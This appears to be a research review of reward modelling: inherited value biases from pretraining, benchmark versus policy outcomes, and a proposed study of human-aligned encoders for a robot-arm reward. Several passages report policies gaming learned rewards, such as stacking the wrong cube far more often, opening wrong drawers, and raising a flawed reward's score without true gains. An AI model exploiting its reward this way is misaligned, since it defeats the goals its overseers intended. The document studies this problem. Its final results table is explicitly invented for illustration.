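*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten public reward models scored different answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Four of the models started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3. A psychology dictionary supplied words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends").

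The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

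Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preferences and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then remained. With a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference. Reward models trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

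The starting models already differed in this way before any reward training. To show this, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward. If the models give an answer probabilities p and q, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is log q − log p, up to a scale and a constant. This can be huge for nonsense that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

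score = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The score measures how much an answer's probability rises from one model to another, but gives little weight to answers that remain very unlikely. An answer that rises from 5% to 50% scores 0.63, while one that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million scores almost zero, despite a 10,000-fold increase. From Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

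The preference data probably contain little that would settle whether love is better than freedom. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give two conditions under which a reward can generalize to new text: its features must capture everything that affects people's preferences, and the training data must cover all combinations of those features. When the second condition isn't met, the starting model can determine what the reward favours, as the scale of colour did in the grouping example.

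But neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so this experiment shows a difference in values rather than a failure to generalize as intended. The researchers trained their reward models with low-rank adaptation, and training all the weights might have narrowed the gap further.

The starting model also affects trained policies. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, with and without reinforcement learning. They had each model choose what to tell someone about, say, a bad cake, and estimated how much weight it put on being informative and on being kind. The dataset shifted these weights, but Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did throughout. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, so the lasting difference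 between them came from the policy's starting model. Any bias the reward model inherited from its own starting model would be an additional effect.

### The same preferences, different strengths

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models and tested how often they picked the one good answer out of four. The table shows the best result for each starting model after training on two preference datasets combined. "Focus" means preferring an answer that addresses the question, and the overall score also covers two further skills.

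| Starting model | Overall | Facts | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

The rewards built on the two Instruct models, which had further training as assistants, score almost the same overall. But the Qwen-based reward is about 10 points better at maths, and the Llama-based one is about 10 points better at safety. Qwen Instruct models are strong at maths, so the reward seems to inherit that ability. Someone choosing by overall score would miss these differences, which could matter a great deal for a particular use.

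The preference data mattered at least as much as the starting model. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, switching from one dataset to the other raised accuracy on focus from 76.2% to 92.3% and lowered it on facts from 75.4% to 62.5%.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own starting model. The researchers used reward models to score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a family that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama) each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The pattern held when the researchers grouped the reward models by preference dataset.

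### Keeping what pretraining taught

Reward training can damage useful features in the starting model. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the part that predicts the next word and training it alongside the reward:

loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss

Both parts use the same embedding, so the text loss discourages changes that would ruin the embedding for generating text. In the most reliable version, the text loss trains the model to assign high probability to the answers people chose.

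The table gives the percentage accuracy of reward models that started from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first test uses new pairs from the training collection, and the other two use unfamiliar data.

| Method | Preferences | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Frozen encoder | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
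| Ordinary training | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary training | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Training on ten times as many preferences did not improve the frozen encoder's results on familiar data. Ordinary training did better because it could change the embedding. On unfamiliar data, training with the text loss on 40,000 preferences gave better results than training without it on 400,000.

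This resembles the results for gLocal and AligNet, where tuning worked best when something kept the encoder close to its starting point. But the text loss also trains the model to write the chosen answers, so preserving old features may not explain the whole gain.

This method may also preserve the starting model's unwanted biases along with the features that help on unfamiliar data. Christian and colleagues tested Gemma- and Llama-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with it on over 630,000 preferences, and still found a striking gap between agency and communion. They suspect that the text loss helps the biases survive, but they did not train matching reward models without it for comparison.

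### From an accurate reward to a good policy

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates several answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

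Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 of the rewards to train the same policy, an early version of Tulu 3 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The table compares rewards that started from different models but were trained with the same preferences, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so their scores are not comparable.

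| Starting model | Preferences | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (early version) | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B (early version) | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

In both comparisons, the Llama-based reward was more accurate and better at picking answers, but it trained a worse policy. With the combined preferences, the policy barely improved. Tulu and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained model, so differences in later training were enough to cause this. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward to their own model instead of using the finished reward.

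Across all 17 runs, the reward's RewardBench 2 score correlates at 0.72 with the trained policy's score. That includes three rewards the researchers made deliberately bad by flipping preferences in their training data. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark could identify a terrible reward, but among reasonable ones the higher scorers tended to train worse policies, mainly because the Llama-based rewards scored highest. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with them.

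One possible explanation is reward variance, the spread in scores that the theorem by Razin and colleagues links to training speed. They also tested this link by training a small language model with six rewards, using a separate reward model as the true reward. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

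The negative correlation for accuracy is due in large part to the sixth reward, which the researchers built artificially by compressing the true reward's scores, giving it perfect accuracy and very low variance. Among the five ordinary rewards, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the rewards in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. The artificial reward does confirm that perfect accuracy isn't enough for fast learning.

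In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The least accurate model had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest gains in its own score, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward. A good reward model therefore needs both accuracy and enough variance for the policy being trained.

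### Forecasting a reward from its starting model

Forecasting a reward model's accuracy before training it would still be useful. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, using 40 starting models of up to about 10 billion parameters. They trained a reward model from each on the same preferences and tested it on the original RewardBench. Reward models trained from the best starting models scored 3% to 14% higher than one trained from a Llama 3 model of similar size.

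The researchers then compared the rewards' accuracy with the starting models' scores on 33 common benchmarks. Scores on several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward accuracy, and the strongest predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. But even the best benchmarks were poor at identifying the top few starting models, which developers need to know.

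A formula that combined two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and model size did better than ANLI. Its lists of the top five to ten models overlapped with the true lists by 18% more on average. However, the researchers fitted the final formula to all 40 models and then compared its rankings on those same models, so the result doesn't establish how well the formula predicts rankings for models it wasn't fitted to.

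The forecast may also depend on the preferences and the benchmark. Ahrabian and colleagues found that rewards were less accurate when they started from later versions of Tulu 3 (84.2% for the first version after pretraining, 81.6% for the next and 80.2% for the last). Malik and colleagues used different preferences and a harder benchmark, and found almost no difference between the same three versions (68.2%, 68.7% and 68.7%).

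Apart from model size, these predictors all measure ability. A model could do well on them and still disagree with people about which situations are alike, and Wynn and colleagues found that language models vary widely in this agreement. Unless it is measured for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the differences between their rewards are not evidence for or against the claim that agreement with people helps.

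## What study would show that human agreement predicts reward generalization

No study so far has fully tested whether human agreement predicts reward generalization. Most either score encoders against human judgments without training a reward, or train rewards without scoring the encoders. Wynn and colleagues did both, but with only 20 models and no distribution shift. To settle the question, a study would score many encoders against people's similarity judgments, fit the same reward on each, change the situation, and check whether the scores predicted which rewards still worked as intended.

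The study must test predictive validity by measuring human agreement before the reward results are known, then checking whether the agreement score predicts those results for encoders and situations that weren't used to choose the score. The score should also predict better than easier methods such as a linear probe, since otherwise there is no need to collect similarity judgments.

As a running example, take a simulated robot arm that moves cups to a shelf for people who don't want it to spill.

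### Measuring agreement before the reward exists

People should judge the similarity of the robot's runs, not of photographs of everyday objects. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared vision models with people on several tests of visual grouping, and the models' rankings on different tests correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. An encoder that matches human judgments about furniture could therefore easily match them poorly on half-spilled cups.

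People would see three runs and pick the two most alike, without being told the robot's task. If they judged similarity with the task in mind, the score would measure agreement with their preferences, as RAPL's triplets did. A different group would state preferences between runs. Many triplets should mix training runs with runs from the changed situations, because Wynn and colleagues found that agreement on comparisons between the two was the better predictor. With 2,000 triplets, an encoder's agreement score would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

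Researchers often fit a linear map to human judgments before scoring an encoder, but this makes encoders hard to tell apart. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted such a map to each of 20 vision models, using human odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset. They then generated artificial choices from one model at a time, refitted all 20 models to those choices, and checked whether the model that produced them scored highest. It did less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. One version of CLIP repeatedly scored highest when another model had produced the choices.

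The main score should therefore use the encoder's distances as they are, although models predict human choices less well without a fitted map. A linear reward reweights the embedding, as a fitted map does, so a fitted score may still be worth reporting if the researchers first run the same recovery test on their own encoders. Avitan and Golan also suggest choosing items on which the models disagree.

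Even a good score may leave many encoders tied. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. For most visual regions, several quite different models scored within the margin of error of the best one. Comparing each model's whole pattern of similarity across brain regions revealed differences between models that had tied. Brain scans are not similarity judgments, but a similar method should work for both. Researchers could score agreement separately for triplets that depend on position, speed or type of object, and compare that profile with a typical person's.

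The study should also score agreement about close neighbours separately. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) tried to predict which vision and language models would work well together. Their score, based on how many nearest neighbours two models share, correlated with success at about 0.9 on two datasets, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for a measure of overall similarity.

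### The same reward on every encoder

Next, the researchers freeze every encoder, scale its embeddings to the same average length, and fit a linear reward to the same preferences with the same settings. They also build a visual reward function from each encoder's embedding distances, because agreement should matter more when nothing reweights those distances. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar design with language models, training four policies from the same starting model on the same questions and changing only the frozen reward model. Evaluators independent of those reward models then judge the results.

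The study should vary the number of preferences, say from 50 to 1,000. Human-aligned encoders are expected to help because feedback leaves the reward ambiguous, so any benefit should shrink as more feedback reduces that ambiguity.

The situation then changes in one respect at a time:

| Change | Example | What happens to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | new lighting and wallpaper | stays as fitted |
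| Objects | bowls and jugs instead of cups | stays as fitted |
| Robot body | a different arm | stays as fitted |
| Users | people who mind delay more than spills | refitted from the same number of choices |
| Separated features | full cups were always red in training and are now blue | stays as fitted |

New users need a refitted reward because they may want something different. The encoder stays frozen, as in the work of Kim and colleagues.

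*Robometer* tested its reward on unseen robots, camera angles and scenes together, which shows that the reward can work under combined changes but not which change would hurt its performance most. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) is a better model for the proposed study because it changed position, viewpoint and object separately, and each time reused its rewards and trained policies on them.

A small change to a task can determine whether training on a learned reward increases an error or eliminates it. In a stacking task from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026), training on a learned reward raised the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two cubes, training on the same reward model eliminated the error.

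The test runs must include failures. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that demonstrations that advance steadily to success can't show whether a reward tracks progress or only elapsed time.

### Scoring both preferences and behaviour

The researchers would collect new human preferences in each changed situation to test whether the reward generalizes as intended. They would also train policies on the reward to test whether it stays accurate when optimized. The simulator can compute a policy's true return from where the cups end up and how much is spilled, neither of which is an input to the reward. Before relying on this return, the researchers should check that it predicts people's choices about as well as people predict one another's.

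Measuring reward accuracy without training policies would take much less work. *RoboReward* gives some support for this, reporting a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy on held-out runs and the success of policies trained on it. But the data points are mostly one model saved at different stages of training. They show that a half-trained reward is worse than a finished one, which is much easier to detect than a difference between two finished rewards.

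Results from language models are less encouraging. Malik and colleagues found that policies trained on rewards with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 were of similar quality. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning. This is very weak evidence either way. All the rank correlations the paper reports are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked six reward models. With six models, 0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.91.

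A rising success rate can be misleading too. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Training on a learned reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points.

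The learned reward had looked accurate beforehand. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures, though, successes scored higher only 53.9% of the time. Those failures made up about 17% of all failures, and successes beat the rest about 91% of the time, so the poor result almost vanished in the total:

0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 ≈ 0.85

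The proposed study should therefore count each kind of failure separately, such as spilling a cup or moving the wrong one.

Luo and colleagues also provide a forecast that human agreement would have to improve on. They predict that an error will become more common in training if the reward gives it a higher average score than the runs it competes with. Wrong-drawer failures, for example, averaged 0.61, against 0.32 for all runs. The forecast was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. Forecasting takes 120 to 512 runs of the starting policy, whereas training one policy takes 5,040. It also needs a fitted reward and labelled failures, so an agreement score could still be useful earlier, when someone is choosing an encoder.

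### How an average correlation can hide a failure

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study on a different question in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They tested more than 40 candidate measures to see which properties of a trained image classifier predict how much accuracy it loses on new images. Their 2,187 networks covered every combination of three settings for each of seven design choices, such as depth and learning rate.

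Jiang and colleagues' main concern was that a measure could score well by accident. For example, a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random would have a rank correlation with generalization of 0.362 across all the networks, which looks respectable. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one choice, calculated the rank correlation within each such group, and averaged the results over the seven choices. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this stricter test.

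An encoder's agreement with people could also predict the quality of its rewards by accident. If encoders trained on captions agree more with people and yield better rewards than other encoders, agreement will appear to predict reward quality, even if it doesn't predict which caption-trained encoders yield better rewards.

Even a measure that does well on the stricter average can fail on some comparisons. Sharpness, which reflects how easily small changes to a network's weights spoil its performance, was one of the better measures, with an average of 0.398. It scored 0.816 for changes in depth, but −0.359 for changes in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so it tended to rank those networks in the wrong order.

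Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued that a generalization measure should be judged by its worst case (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). For each change of setting, they counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization. Each of the 24 measures they tested was wrong every time for at least one change of setting.

They also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from noise. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, 328 remained. Without this filter, a measure's score would depend partly on whether it happened to match random differences.

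Suppose the encoder with higher human agreement is the better of two 90% of the time under four of the five changes in the table, but only 10% of the time when correlated features separate. The average is 74%, but someone who wants full cups kept level whatever their colour would do better to choose the encoder with lower agreement. The study should report each change separately, give the worst result as much prominence as the average, and ignore pairs of encoders whose results differ by less than the noise.

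### How many encoders the study needs

A correlation from only a few encoders is very imprecise. Hu and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 between nearest-neighbour accuracy and robot success came from ten encoders, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.98. That interval excludes zero, but it includes both moderately strong and nearly perfect correlations. With six models, as in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to reach statistical significance.

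To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = 3 + (2.80 / atanh(r))²

independent encoders, where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

| True correlation | Independent encoders needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 194 |

Independent encoders are hard to find. Of the 47 models that Höfling and colleagues tested, 26 share one architecture and one set of indoor photographs. Gröger and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 across 392 merged models, but these come from 14 starting models, each merged across 28 pairs of tasks.

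The loss can be large. If there are m encoders in each family, and family membership accounts for a share a of the variation in agreement and a share b of the variation in reward accuracy, the effective number of encoders is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · a · b)

With 60 encoders in 12 families of five, and a and b both 0.7, the effective sample size is about 20. A study that seems large enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 could then reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or higher.

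Reinforcement learning adds noise of its own. Hu and colleagues saw one encoder's success rate move by about 25 points with different random seeds. Suppose the encoders' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and the results for a single encoder vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15. The noise makes a true correlation of 0.4 look smaller than it is:

| Policies per encoder | Correlation the study would see | Encoders needed | Policies in total |
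|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 158 | 158 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 69 | 345 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 58 | 580 |

Training one policy on each of many encoders takes the least compute. But there may not be 158 unrelated encoders that suit the task, so training several seeds per encoder is probably better.

### Separating agreement from general ability

Agreement with human similarity judgments could predict good rewards merely because more capable encoders do better on both. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models that generalize better also resemble the human visual system and one another more closely. The same may hold for agreement with similarity judgments.

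Model size is another possible confound. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), larger image generators agreed more with people on two tests of how natural images look, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.80 across 25 models. The correlations were weaker across 12 encoders, at 0.38 and −0.11. Twelve encoders are too few to conclude that size doesn't matter for them, since the interval around 0.38 runs from −0.25 to 0.78.

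The usual remedy is partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities vary together once a third is held constant. If x is agreement, y is reward accuracy and z is ability,

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) · (1 − r_yz²))

If human agreement and reward accuracy correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with ability, their partial correlation controlling for ability is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02. Ability would then explain nearly all of the correlation between agreement and accuracy.

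But nobody can measure ability perfectly. If only 60% of the variation in the ability score reflects true ability, its correlations with agreement and reward accuracy drop from 0.7 to about 0.54. The formula then gives 0.29. A study could therefore adjust for measured ability and still find a sizable correlation between agreement and reward accuracy that is due to ability.

Adjusting for probe accuracy can also remove part of a real effect, because a human-like arrangement may help rewards by making task information easier to extract. The researchers should therefore report results with and without this adjustment. Comparing the two would help show whether agreement adds anything beyond the information a probe detects, which supporters and opponents dispute.

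Partial correlation also assumes linear relationships. Träuble and colleagues avoided this assumption in their test of disentanglement. They predicted each encoder's success from that of the five encoders with the most similar probe accuracy, then analysed only the difference between actual and predicted success.

As a further check, the researchers would fit their forecasting rule on all families but one, predict the results for the held-out family, and repeat this for each family. They should also test whether agreement predicts results within families, because differences between families could otherwise account for the whole correlation.

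### Tuning copies of the same encoder

No adjustment can cover confounds that nobody thought to measure. An experiment can do better by changing agreement deliberately. The researchers would start with encoders from many families and make ten copies of each. One copy stays as it is. The other nine train on triplets of robot runs, with three kinds of label at three doses, say 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 triplets:

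- Human labels come from people's similarity judgments.
- Shuffled labels are the same answers, randomly reassigned to different triplets.
- Simulator labels come from distances between lists of object positions, speeds and fill levels.

All copies are tuned with the same images, training procedure and constraint on moving away from the original encoder, and each set of copies sees randomly drawn triplets. Two copies of the same encoder have the same size and earlier training, so these can't explain a difference between them. Each existing tuning study had some control, but none compared human labels with a strong non-human alternative on the same images.

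The shuffled labels show the effect of extra training alone. The simulator labels are a tougher test because they add information about the task without using human similarity judgments. If human labels still produce better rewards, especially among copies with similar probe accuracy, that would be strong evidence that agreement with humans itself improves rewards.

The doses help rule out other explanations. If agreement is the cause, rewards should keep improving as agreement rises. If they improve at the lowest dose and then get worse while agreement keeps rising, something else about the tuning is responsible.

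This experiment needs fewer independent encoders than the correlational study. Suppose human labels improve reward accuracy by 3 points more than simulator labels, and this advantage varies between starting encoders with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 24 starting encoders would then give an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten copies of each makes 240 encoders. With five seeds in the original situation and in each of the five changed ones, the researchers would train 7,200 policies per task, fewer than the 11,520 that Träuble and colleagues trained.

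### Putting the predictions on record

With so many encoders, scores and changes, the study could easily find something by chance. Before fitting any rewards, the researchers should publish their choice of main agreement score and control variables, the smallest effect they would care about, and their predicted ranking of the encoders under each change.

*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) used a decision rule fixed in advance to test whether people's similarity judgments predicted which pairs of categories would be hard for a learning program. One set of judgments gave a partial correlation of −0.10 across 61 pairs, and another gave −0.41 across 32. The larger correlation might have looked significant on its own (p = 0.039), but its p-value rose to 0.079 after correction for testing two datasets, and the study classed the result as inconclusive.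 The encoder's distances partly matched people's similarity judgments, but that match was not enough to establish which pairs would be hard to learn.

### Reading the results

The results in the table below are invented. The correlations come from 60 unrelated encoders and the tuning results from 24 starting encoders. "Adjusted" means after controlling for ability and probe accuracy. The tuning column gives the reward accuracy of copies tuned on human labels minus that of copies tuned on simulator labels, in percentage points.

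| Change | Agreement and reward accuracy | The same, adjusted | Tuning: human minus simulator | Agreement and true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.55 | 0.35 | +4 | 0.35 |
| Objects | 0.60 | 0.40 | +6 | 0.40 |
| Robot body | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Users | 0.35 | 0.05 | +1 | 0.15 |
| Separated features | 0.10 | −0.30 | −5 | −0.35 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.12 | +1.2 | 0.13 |

Apart from the average correlation of 0.40, the results in the table are evidence against the broad claim that human agreement predicts reward generalization. Researchers who reported only the average would probably make that claim.

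If agreement still predicts accuracy for new appearances and new objects after adjusting for ability and task information, human labels work better than simulator labels, and the benefit extends to the robot's behaviour, the supporters of human-aligned encoders would be right about those cases. If agreement no longer predicts accuracy for new robot bodies and new users after the same adjustment, and human labels add almost nothing, the results there would fit the view that task information explains the accuracy.

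When the correlated features no longer occur together, choosing the encoder with higher agreement makes the reward generalize worse. This could plausibly happen because people judged runs with red cups to be alike, so tuning strengthened colour where the reward needed to ignore it. Sceptics could fairly cite this row as the reason not to trust a reward on the basis of its encoder's agreement score.

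To support one view in general, the results would have to follow the same pattern throughout:

| View | Adjusted correlation | Tuning | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement itself helps | clearly positive under every change | human labels win, by more at higher doses | rises with agreement |
| Task information matters | near zero for agreement, while the probe predicts well | simulator labels do as well or better | follows probe accuracy |
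| No encoder score can vouch for a reward | every score fails under at least one change | gains vanish or reverse under some changes | can fall even when reward accuracy rises |

With 60 encoders and two control variables, the adjusted correlation of 0.10 for a new robot body has a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.35, so agreement might still matter a fair amount even though the estimate is near zero. The tuning result for the new body is more precise. If the difference between human and simulator labels varies by 5 points from one starting encoder to another, an average difference of zero across 24 encoders rules out an advantage of much more than 2 points for either kind of label.
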